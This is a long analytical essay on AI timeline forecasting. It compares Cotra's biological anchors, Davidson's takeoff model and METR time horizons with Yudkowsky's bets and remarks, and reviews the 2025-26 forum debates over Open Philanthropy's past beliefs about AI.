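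| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Alexander wrote that rerunning the model with Epoch's numbers gives AGI in 2030. According to Crox, those numbers bring the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

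Crox got the lower requirement by estimating that the best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 1 per cent of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Crox started from 2.5 per cent, so needed a little over five.

The 2.5 per cent is largely a judgement, and Crox called it the more debatable of his two changes. He drew on interviews with researchers and on a METR test in which late-2024 models matched the scores that people reached in about four hours of research engineering. But a model can do well on short, well-defined tasks without being able to take over many of a researcher's duties.

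Crox reached the date of 2030 in a further step, by working out three scenarios in a spreadsheet. The central scenario allowed for slower growth in computation and algorithms and gave 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario gave 2026 and the conservative one 2035. His mean of 2030 appears to be the average of the three dates. He stated no probabilities for the scenarios and warned that they were highly speculative.

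This weakens the claim that Cotra's model would have given a date of 2030 with better inputs alone. Crox replaced a requirement derived largely from biology with one extrapolated from what AI could already do. His rerun is good evidence that faster growth makes Davidson's date earlier, by about five years when only the measured inputs are updated. It doesn't support using the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs.

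### Two kinds of horizon

Some people have also compared Cotra's horizon lengths with METR's time horizons. Alexander argued that METR's results rule out her "seconds" anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet AGI has not arrived. He also thought the "years" anchor was unlikely, since people can divide most long projects into shorter parts.

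But the two horizons measure different things. METR's describes what a model can do after training, and Cotra's describes how long feedback takes during training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes METR's measure a function of effective training compute,

*Y* = *F*(*AC*),

where *Y* is the time horizon, *A* the algorithmic multiplier and *C* the training compute. So *Y* is a result of training. In Cotra's formula, horizon length is one of the factors that determine how much training costs.

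A model can therefore have a short horizon in Cotra's sense and a long one in METR's. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, with feedback after about a second. If such a model can then work for hours by linking many short steps, that quick feedback was enough to train it for longer work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If anything, the rise in METR's horizons slightly favours Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

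The support is slight because developers now also reward models for completing longer tasks, and METR's figure doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from that training. A direct test would compare how much computation models need to reach the same ability with immediate and delayed feedback.

Alexander also mentioned the AI Futures Project's guess that AI will need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. He concluded that, if so, all of Cotra's horizon anchors were wrong by at least an order of magnitude. That doesn't follow, because an AI system may need to be able to complete a month-long project without its developers having to wait a month for each piece of feedback.

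### Why the anchors remain untested

Confirming an anchor would require training a transformative model and finding that it needed roughly the predicted amount of computation, which nobody has done. So far the evidence can only count against low estimates of the computation required, as companies train larger models without transforming the economy.

Even that depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, 12 times the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸. At the slower rate Cotra assumed for that anchor, the run was equivalent to only 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below the median. The run is therefore evidence against the lifetime anchor mainly if the faster rate is right. Cotra gave this anchor only 5 per cent of her probability, so its failure would hardly affect her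 forecast.

The short-horizon anchor should face a better test soon. Its median of 10³¹ FLOP is about 80 times the higher figure for Grok 4. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the largest run will reach that median in early 2027. A failure to produce transformative AI then would not refute the anchor, because half of its probability is above the median, but each larger run that also failed would strengthen the case against it.

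The starting point for counting algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *Open Thread 422* quotes Schneider-Joseph on Cotra's estimate that machine learning was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. He pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

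This is a serious problem for the calculation, even though Cotra used a smaller allowance, a factor of ten, in her final estimate of the compute needed to run the model. Her forecast lowers the requirement to account for each improvement since 2020. If the evidence doesn't identify 2020 as the starting year, forecasters can't be sure which improvements the requirement already includes. At threefold progress a year, a five-year error in the starting year changes the requirement by a factor of 243.

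The 2050 median is unresolved for similar reasons. With the corrected inputs, it looks late if the medium-horizon network is roughly the right target, but both the target and future growth are uncertain. In one scenario, algorithms improve threefold a year until 2030 and then stop improving, while spending and prices follow Cotra's trends. Without her limits on algorithmic gains, the medium-horizon network would then become affordable in about 2036 and the long-horizon network in about 2057.

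## Yudkowsky's expectations compared with what happened

Unlike Cotra, Yudkowsky published no inputs or yearly probabilities to compare with what happened. Readers have had to piece together his expectations from remarks, some of them half in jest, about different events.

| Statement | Event | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with Caplan, January 2017 | unaligned AI ends the world before 2030 | partly a joke, for $100 |
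| Essay, December 2021 | AGI, with a median "well before 2050" | sincere, but without a year |
| Twitter post, December 2022 | a child conceived that month lives to see kindergarten | a guess, without a number |
| Bets on the forecasting site Manifold | AI wipes out humanity by 2030 | up to 40 per cent, mostly for play money |

### The bet on 2030

Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky, who wrote them. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world.

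People describe these as even odds because each man stands to gain $100, but Yudkowsky also has the use of Caplan's money for 13 years. If *p* is his probability that the world ends and *r* is the real interest rate he would otherwise pay to borrow, the bet is worth taking when

100 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹³.

With no interest, *p* has to be at least 50 per cent. At 2 per cent interest it only has to be 35 per cent, and at 5.5 per cent the bet breaks even for someone sure the world will survive. Caplan therefore saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

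Yudkowsky explained his motive in a comment under the announcement. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked him to bet on the world's survival, in the joking hope that Caplan's luck would protect it. He stressed that this was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance", but added that readers might draw conclusions from his having felt that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. The bet is good evidence that he took an early date seriously in 2017, but not that he thought it 50 per cent likely.

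Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is also about extinction, so if AGI arrives in 2028 and people survive, Yudkowsky will lose even though 2050 was much too late a date for AGI.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that Greg Colburn had accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky. Colburn gets $250 now and owes $500 in 2030 if the world has not ended. He has the use of the money for less than four years, so getting it early is worth much less to him than it was to Yudkowsky. At 2 per cent interest, he needs to think the world has at least a 46 per cent chance of ending, which makes his bet stronger evidence that he expects extinction than Yudkowsky's was. Caplan still scoffs at the idea of extinction, though he accepts that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

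### The essay and the kindergarten post

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky also said that if AGI came from a method as inefficient as gradient descent, it would probably come before 2040, though he put three question marks after the year. He said he tried to move his own estimates a little later, because events had tended to take longer than he expected. He advised people to plan on no more than two years' warning. These remarks fit a median in the 2030s, but also one in the late 2020s or early 2040s.

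On 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he wanted to temper the excitement. He guessed that AGI would not come just from scaling ChatGPT and that it would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that a child conceived that day might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Such a child would be born in about September 2023 and start kindergarten in 2028 or 2029, so "surprisingly long" seems to have meant at least five or six years.

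One reader took "a fair chance" to mean even odds and got a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. The phrase could mean that, but it could equally mean a 30 or 70 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky had begun by saying that he could be wrong. Another reader combined the post with the essay, a 2023 article and the Manifold bets, and estimated his median at 2029. That is hard to reconcile with the bets, since someone who gives extinction a 40 per cent chance by 2030 has a median later than 2030. This reader also treated AGI's arrival and everyone's death as one event, although Yudkowsky may expect little time between them.

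### Scoring a direction against a distribution

Readers who credit Yudkowsky with the better forecast argue that "well before 2050" is clear enough, since it implies a median of 2045 at the latest and more naturally about 2040. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 eight months after he published the essay, and many forecasters have since moved to even earlier dates. On this view, he deserves credit for identifying the direction of her error, even though he did not name a year.

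Others object that this makes the difference between them look larger than it was. Yudkowsky's complaints about Cotra's forecast usually mention 2050 and leave out the spread around it. One commenter compared the forecast with a life table. In 1990, a 52-year-old American woman could expect to live about 30 more years, but nobody would have taken this as a prediction that she would die in 2020. Cotra's model gave transformative AI roughly a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. If Yudkowsky's median was 2040, the two disagreed about whether that chance was 25 or 50 per cent.

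If readers score the two by the probabilities they gave to what happens, the result depends heavily on the median assigned to Yudkowsky.

| Yudkowsky's assumed median | If transformative AI arrives by then | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | he does 2 times better | Cotra does 1.5 times better |
| 2030 | he does about 6 times better | Cotra does about 1.8 times better |

If Yudkowsky's median was 2030, he gains much more from an early arrival, but he could also lose that comparison in a little over three years. A reader who scores him as though he had said 2030 whenever AI advances quickly, and only "before 2050" whenever it disappoints, gives him the benefit of both forecasts. Cotra can't benefit this way because her published probabilities are fixed. A commenter who disclosed a friendship with her thought it was bad manners for Yudkowsky to attack a clear forecast without publishing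 one of his own.

He may also turn out to be wrong in the other direction. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median for transformative AI was 2038, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. If it arrives in 2038, Cotra's median of 2050 will have been 12 years too late and a median of 2029 nine years too early. A three-year difference in error would be a poor basis for calling one forecast absurd and the other prescient.

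Yudkowsky has made two clearer predictions about AI whose outcomes are known. The bet against AlphaGo shows that he underestimated AI in 2016. Later he gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's. But his opponent was Christiano, not Cotra, and two results are too few to show that Yudkowsky is generally good at timing.

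Yudkowsky replies that he never meant to compete on dates. In the comments on his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He said he had called her dates too late only because people insisted that a Bayesian who sees a predictable error must give its direction. This matches the position he settled on in the essay.

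The answer defends him against the charge that he failed to supply a distribution, since someone can show that a calculation is unsound without offering a better one. But it also limits how much credit he can take, because if his main claim was that nobody could know the date, neither an early nor a late arrival would confirm it. The commenter who cited the kindergarten post also noticed that Yudkowsky had strongly attacked the 2050 median but had rarely objected in public to very early dates. Yudkowsky replied that he had disliked the title *AI 2027* but had said nothing because he did not expect objecting to have any effect. He said he had been telling people for years to stop trading timelines, which he compared to astrological signs.

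### Whether a new paradigm arrived

In the essay, Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a different route to AGI before anyone could afford Cotra's. The most plausible candidate for such a route since then is the reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes about two FLOP per parameter in use. Researchers use the term "test-time compute" for the computation a model uses while answering. Earlier chatbots usually began their answers at once. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained partly by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to good results. If such a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning where an older one would have written a 100-token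 answer, it uses about 100 times as much test-time compute.

The first argument for calling this a new paradigm is that it let OpenAI make a much better model without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. By rough estimates, GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 took 5 × 10²⁵, only two and a half times as much. Yudkowsky had predicted this sort of behaviour when he wrote that researchers would look for methods that needed less compute instead of continuing on the same path.

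Yudkowsky's description of earlier shifts also supports the case. He distinguished them by how AI uses computing power: chess programs used it during the game, while deep learning uses it mostly for training. Reasoning models shift some of it back to when the model is running, as in the chess programs.

However, a reasoning model is still a large neural network trained by gradient descent, and most of its knowledge comes from ordinary language-model training. Its parameters stay fixed while it reasons. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander accepted that test-time compute had caused a "kink" in METR's time horizons around 2024, but he did not think it was the paradigm-breaking insight he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. The relationship between computation and performance had mostly stayed predictable, and he thought the effect was probably too small to matter much in a forecasting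 model that spans so many orders of magnitude.

Whether a discovery such as longer reasoning looks like a modest improvement or a large departure from the trend depends on the rate of algorithmic progress one compares it with. If longer reasoning let a model reach a given standard with a tenth of the training compute, the saving would equal about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress at the threefold annual rate Epoch measured. At the rate Cotra assumed for her report's medium-horizon network, it would equal more than six and a half years.

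The gain may also be hard to repeat. A commenter who defended Cotra thought test-time compute had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but that running these models for longer would soon cost more than hiring people. That would matter because Cotra's definition counts only profitable uses. The commenter added that reinforcement learning is far less efficient than ordinary training, and that some of the early gains came easily because developers had used little of it before.

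Yudkowsky also argued that a much smaller discovery could invalidate Cotra's forecast. He wrote that even a shift the size of mixture-of-experts, which he counted as part of deep learning, would invalidate her calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. Epoch's estimate of threefold progress a year implies a ninefold reduction in two years. If that estimate is roughly right, ordinary improvements have already exceeded his threshold.

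But a ninefold reduction fits Cotra's model as easily as a twofold one and gives an earlier date. Passing Yudkowsky's test shows that her rate was too slow, but her framework can still represent what happened. To support his stronger claim, a new method would have to use computation so differently that her parameters no longer described it. Reasoning models fit her framework slightly less well, because it counts training compute and leaves out how long a model spends on an answer, but training compute still matters.

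The lack of a larger shift by 2026 is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he was arguing about the three decades before 2050 and allowed that if AGI came early, it might use technology very similar to that of 2021. His guess that GPT models would level off not far beyond GPT-3 has held up less well. In a 2023 interview, he acknowledged that GPT-4 was in some ways already beyond where he had thought the approach would scale. His exact claim remains untested, though, because it was about a brain-sized model trained with the techniques of the time, and nobody has built one.

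### An earlier date for a different reason

Alexander credits Yudkowsky with arguing that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would replace it with something better before the 2050s, so Cotra's date was too late in both cases. Alexander thinks the first possibility came true and that the reasoning was therefore "basically on the mark".

It is too early to credit Yudkowsky with being right that 2050 was too late a date for AGI. AGI has not arrived, deep learning may still stall, and nobody can say how long a replacement would take. Yudkowsky also guessed that GPT models would soon level off. If AGI does come early from scaled-up language models, he will have been right that 2050 was too late, but the route will be closer to the one Cotra studied than to the one he thought likely.

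The evidence on Cotra's inputs is more favorable to Yudkowsky. He thought people could graph the growth of computation but not of knowledge. He was right to distrust her rate of algorithmic progress, the input that represents growing knowledge, because it was a poor forecast. He had also demanded that anyone whose model could produce a year like 2050 make bold predictions about the near future. Cotra's inputs included such a prediction for computation, which came close to the size of the largest known training run of 2025.

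A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* agreed that Cotra's dates were too late but blamed a different main mistake: leaving out the feedback loop that Davidson later added. This omission could explain a large error in the final date, but it does not explain the faster progress between 2020 and 2025 well, because Alexander judged in February 2026 that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development.

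## How the two sides were judged in 2025 and 2026

On 20 December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked people to prove him wrong about Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote that people often asked him in private what he thought of effective altruism, and that he felt guilty about criticising the movement without letting its members respond. His criticism rested on the belief that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in Oxford, had reached bad conclusions about AI by invalid reasoning. He also thought those conclusions had controlled funding, and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

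Yudkowsky's main example of a bad timeline was Cotra's report. His example of a bad estimate of danger came from a report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, who had put the risk of ruin from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that both reports represented the foundation's outlook, and that his institute, MIRI, should expect its chances of a grant to depend on that outlook. He was criticising an organisation that had decided how much money MIRI would get, though he said he was an outsider and might have the facts wrong.

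He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the risk of ruin above 10 per cent had controlled substantial grants, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He did not count private discussion, forum posts by mid-level staff, or public statements that AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such statements to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers on their way to the lifeboats that the ship has a 10 per cent chance of going down within a week.

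In replies on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky explained why he chose ChatGPT as the cut-off. He believed the foundation had arrived at opinions that suited the people whose approval it wanted. He thought ChatGPT changed which opinions those people looked down on, so anything staff said afterwards was no evidence of how they had reasoned before.

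### Long medians and early scenarios

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted part of the description. He wrote that if one had to give the organisation a single view in about 2020, it would be a median AI timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10 per cent chance of ruin. But he thought these beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research, because almost everyone prefers to plan for earlier AI and higher risk, the situations they have the best chance of influencing.

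Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made the same argument in more detail. He said that many staff had medians of less than 30 years and put the risk above 10 per cent. His impression was that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at such scenarios. He pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 statement that a chance of more than 10 per cent within 20 years was important to how highly the foundation ranked AI.

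A funder can have a long median timeline for transformative AI and still make grants for its early arrival. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but expects a grant to do five times as much good if that happens. The early scenario contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit of expected benefit and the later ones contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so more than half the expected benefit comes from a scenario the funder considers unlikely.

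Karnofsky's 2016 statement is public and much older than ChatGPT, so it is good evidence that early scenarios influenced the foundation's priorities. The claim that those scenarios received most of the money is weaker, because Shlegeris did not break down the grants and admitted he was unsure how to measure this.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He replied that papers tend to do more harm than good when a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, but offers to pay for some papers just in case. Shlegeris asked whether this meant that his own evidence had no bearing on the claim Yudkowsky wanted contradicted. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky had first asked who controlled the money and was now arguing about what the money had achieved.

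He also suspected that researchers told the foundation what it wanted to hear. Shah had seen staff try to prevent this. Someone at Open Philanthropy once declined to give him their opinion because they didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. Shah allowed that researchers might have conformed anyway, and one refusal does not show that the precaution worked.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, objected to judging decisions by forecasts at all. He wrote that a financial trader cares a lot about whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, but much less about having a full probability distribution for its price. He had spent considerable time asking what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse, because many of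 them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy.

This is a reasonable defence of the grants. But if the foundation would have acted on early scenarios whatever the median was, then Cotra's median of 2050 did less damage than Yudkowsky supposes, and her report was also less useful to the foundation.

### What the foundation was willing to publish

Davidson's model of AI takeoff is the best candidate for an earlier forecast that carried Open Philanthropy's name. The foundation published it in January 2023, two months too late for Yudkowsky's test. Someone who had worked on its engineering said that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, spent the next year adding features and responding to feedback, and had essentially finished the report well before ChatGPT. Shah added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have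 noticed a change in public opinion, changed its strategy and finished such a polished report in two months.

This comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's test. It shows that Open Philanthropy was funding and preparing to publish work that led to earlier dates while 2050 was still its best-known figure. But he asked for evidence that the foundation had promoted such work before ChatGPT, which this does not provide.

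Another commenter recalled that in 2018 about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI gave a confidential talk. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. If the memory is accurate, it helps both sides, because it shows that people close to the foundation considered short timelines and that the public heard less about them than insiders did.

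The people from Oxford gave the clearest answer. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said that Toby Ord's median estimate in 2017 was that AGI was 15 years away. Ord then shared the results of an exercise he ran that year at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Staff drew probability curves for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

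The middle of these is 2034, then 17 years away, and six of the eight expected AGI within 18 years. Ord's figures are strong evidence against the claim that Oxford had settled on 30 years or more. They are weaker evidence about influence, since Open Philanthropy did not base its spending on eight private curves. MacAskill also remembered that people around the foundation, including close advisers, generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report predicted.

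Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum gave these two answers more karma than the post itself. The totals below come from a copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that preserves the names and scores.

| Post or comment | Karma |
|---|---|
| MacAskill, on Ord's median in 2017 | 77 |
| Ord, on the eight Oxford medians | 67 |
| Yudkowsky's post | 52 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, on the reports as earnest attempts | 32 |
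| titotal, on the events not having happened yet | 21 |
| Matthew Barnett, on the definition of transformative AI | 19 |
| Yudkowsky's answer to Cotton-Barratt | 16 |

Ord and MacAskill are leading figures in the movement that runs the forum, so the scores may partly reflect loyalty. But Yudkowsky had asked for information that outsiders didn't have, and their comments provided it. LessWrong readers were probably kinder to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, since it appeared on an audio feed that takes only posts that have at least 125 karma or that moderators have curated.

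Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky had overstated his case but was right about how the foundation's beliefs differed from his own. Cotton-Barratt had seen the reports as honest attempts to find the truth and to let other people argue with the reasoning. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were "very earnest people", but he thought they had underestimated how hard it is to form beliefs about AI without being swayed by friends and funders, and that their earnestness did not excuse this.

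### The contest and the superforecasters

Yudkowsky extended his suspicion to the superforecasters. He claimed that a funder could hire such a group and be told that AI had a 1 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter checked the 2022 tournament report and found that the superforecasters had put the chance at 5 per cent or more. Another reply pointed out that they had been much more sceptical about AI than Open Philanthropy, the opposite of what one would expect from people who wanted to please the foundation. They had expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025.

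Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy welcomed only one sort of disagreement. He cited a contest in which the foundation invited people to change its views on AI, and said that it had predictably given all the money to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. He did not list the winners. The commenter who responded neither confirmed nor denied his description of them, but said the foundation had held the contest only because FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had started it and then collapsed. The commenter had the impression that the entries had not excited Open Philanthropy.

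Even if every winner argued for less concern, that alone would not prove bias. Judges can only choose from the entries they receive, and a foundation already known for worrying about AI would attract people who thought it worried too much. A better test would compare the winners with losing entries of similar quality that argued for earlier dates or greater danger.

Yudkowsky's explanation is also hard to refute, because he can explain forecasters' agreement with a funder as flattery and their disagreement as what the funder secretly wants. The same commenter noted that one could just as easily tell the opposite story, in which a funder wants forecasters with more extreme views than its own so that it looks moderate.

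The commenter's simpler explanation was that almost everyone underestimated AI progress in the 2020s, including the AI forecasters whom the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had commissioned. Steinhardt then said that Open Philanthropy had paid for those forecasts, which makes them weaker independent evidence. But he had also consulted some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and they too had been surprised by the progress. Yudkowsky conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the view that the superforecasters' forecast was honest but terrible.

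### One bad number

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, was much kinder to Cotra. He called her work the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and credited it with anticipating both the importance of scale and the AI boom. He admitted he had found her way of measuring progress "deeply unintuitive" in 2022. Since then, AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, and researchers could still express better methods as a multiple of computing power.

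He thought the forecast failed mainly because it assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, and that smaller errors in the same direction made it worse. He found this encouraging, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast that still looked good six years later. However, as the hand calculation for the medium-horizon network showed, a faster rate has this effect only if one also removes Cotra's limit on the total gain.

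Because AGI has not arrived, Alexander judged that the corrected model "looked good" by comparing it with current opinion, which he said places AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Some of the people who hold that opinion reached it by modifying Cotra's model. Kokotajlo said in the December thread that he still saw his work as building on hers, although another commenter found this an odd way to assign credit. Since these forecasts derive from her model, their agreement with a corrected version of it is weak evidence that the framework was right.

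Alexander also quoted nostalgebraist's complaint that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things", because she had researched algorithmic progress least. But that is easier to see now than in 2020. Her estimate of the training requirement spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, so it was sensible to work hardest on that. Alexander and Hobbhahn more usefully suggested that she could have entered the growth rates as probability distributions. A formal sensitivity analysis might then have identified the crucial input, and her model would have assigned a higher probability to dates as early as today's median, which it put at 10 per cent or less.

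A commenter under Alexander's post suggested, less charitably, that social pressure may have more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance, without any deliberate dishonesty. On this view, a better figure for algorithms would only have led her to adjust something else. The commenter found it suspicious that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, given that she attributed it more to further thought than to events.

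Alexander replied that he had considered this but believed it less after looking into it. Cotra had relied on practically the only available study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose a different number. This also weakens nostalgebraist's complaint about her use of time, since she would not have found much more evidence by reading more. The commenter answered that her revision made about five changes that moved the date earlier, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. She could therefore have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other reasonable ways.

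The answer shows that Cotra could have skewed her forecast, but not that she did. The timing counts slightly against Yudkowsky's version of the theory, in which ChatGPT changed what people could respectably believe, because Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 before ChatGPT was released. The commenter acknowledged this and conceded that the hypothesis was worryingly hard to test.

### Estimates that touch reality

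On 15 February 2026, a LessWrong user posted a rebuttal to Alexander, arguing that the real disagreement was about which methods of reasoning keep arguments connected to the world. Cotra believed that reasonable guesses about an unfamiliar subject could be combined into a useful estimate, while Yudkowsky believed that people can't make good numerical estimates about something they don't understand.

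The rebuttal compares her method with a Fermi estimate, in which someone multiplies several rough guesses to find a quantity such as the number of car dealerships in the United States. If there are *n* guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The typical error in the product is

2^√*n*,

which for five guesses is a factor of about 4.7. That is impressive for an estimate nobody had to leave the house to make. The user's own attempt at the dealerships was wrong by a factor of ten.

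The method fails when one guess has nothing to support it. If four inputs are wrong by a factor of two and the fifth by a factor of 1,000, the product is typically wrong by a factor of a little over 1,000, and the care spent on the other four makes almost no difference. According to the rebuttal, Cotra's estimate of the training requirement is an unsupported guess of this kind. The user argued that averaging several such guesses does not help if the process that generates them is faulty.

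Shah had already defended the connection to reality in the December thread. He adapted Churchill's remark about democracy, calling the report's approach the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others. He thought the main answer to Yudkowsky was that people had tried this style of reasoning on a few cases with known answers, such as comparisons between natural and artificial devices, and it seemed to work more or less.

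But Shah also called the argument "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense, and another commenter asked whether such an argument should change anybody's mind much. The commenter reasoned that if AGI is coming in a particular year, we should expect to find good arguments for that year, but crazy arguments can be found for every year, so finding one hardly changes the odds. Shah replied that he gave the framework a medium probability of being generally good, which is too high for the kind of crazy argument that can be found for every year. He added that people who begin with very vague opinions can reasonably change them a lot on weak evidence.

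He worried about the assumption that nature's advantage over human engineering is about the same size in different fields. The evidence for it was an eight-page document. He suggested choosing in advance which measurements to compare, adding more examples, and repeating the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000. If nature's advantage is similar across fields at any given time, engineers must also have been reducing it at similar rates in each field.

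He sketched a reason why it might be true. Evolution and human engineers could both be so far from the best possible designs that, whatever they are designing, the difference between their results depends mostly on how thoroughly each has searched. Nobody has shown this, and Shah thought checking it would have been less valuable than Davidson's work. His list is still the most constructive response to the dispute, because in it he specified what evidence would make the brain comparison more or less credible.

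Yudkowsky's exchange with Kokotajlo concerned a different weakness. Kokotajlo said he had once changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why not admit that the intuition comes first, if the same method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. He saw the model as a tool for stating and refining a judgement. This modest claim is probably correct, but it doesn't support any particular date.

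One commenter on the rebuttal thought Cotra should have kept her number private. In 2015 the commenter had to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later, and found that different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The commenter's report explained why no useful estimate was possible and set out how to respond to various possible events. Cotra's readers would have lost something if she had kept her number private, since Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn argued for earlier dates by changing inputs she had published.

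### Robustness or luck

Alexander and the rebuttal's writer disagree most sharply about the extreme anchors. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and Alexander wrote that he could not tell whether this meant the model was working as intended or Cotra had been lucky.

The rebuttal compares the evolution anchor to a government economist's forecast of 2.5 per cent growth that also gives a 10 per cent probability to a collapse caused by the Second Coming and another 10 per cent to an enormous boom brought by friendly aliens. A prime minister would not be reassured to hear that these possibilities balance. The rebuttal argues that the evolution anchor is similarly unreassuring because over 90 per cent of its computation belongs to nematodes.

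The anchors balance because Cotra put equal weight on either side of the medium-horizon network. That network has a weight of 30 per cent. The three anchors that need less computation have a combined weight of 35 per cent, and the two that need more, together with the chance that no anchor is enough, also have 35 per cent.

For simplicity, this example assumes that when a project can afford that network's median requirement, it can also afford all of the lower requirements and none of the higher ones. In that year, the probability that transformative AI is affordable is 35 + 15 = 50 per cent. Removing the other anchors from both sides leaves it at 50 per cent, as Alexander says, but removing them from only one side changes it greatly.

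| Anchors kept | Probability in the same year |
|---|---|
| All of them | 50% |
| Medium-horizon network only | 50% |
| Medium-horizon network and lower requirements | 77% |
| Medium-horizon network and higher requirements | 23% |

The estimate is not robust, because dropping only one side would change it. Dropping both leaves it in place because Cotra gave them equal weight, and she said she had relied on intuition for much of that division. The cancellation therefore results from her judgement and is not separate evidence that the middle is correct.

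It is too early to say that Cotra's average landed near the true requirement by luck, because nobody knows the true requirement. Alexander wrote that the average came close, but he based this only on AI's present state and his sense of how far AI still has to go.

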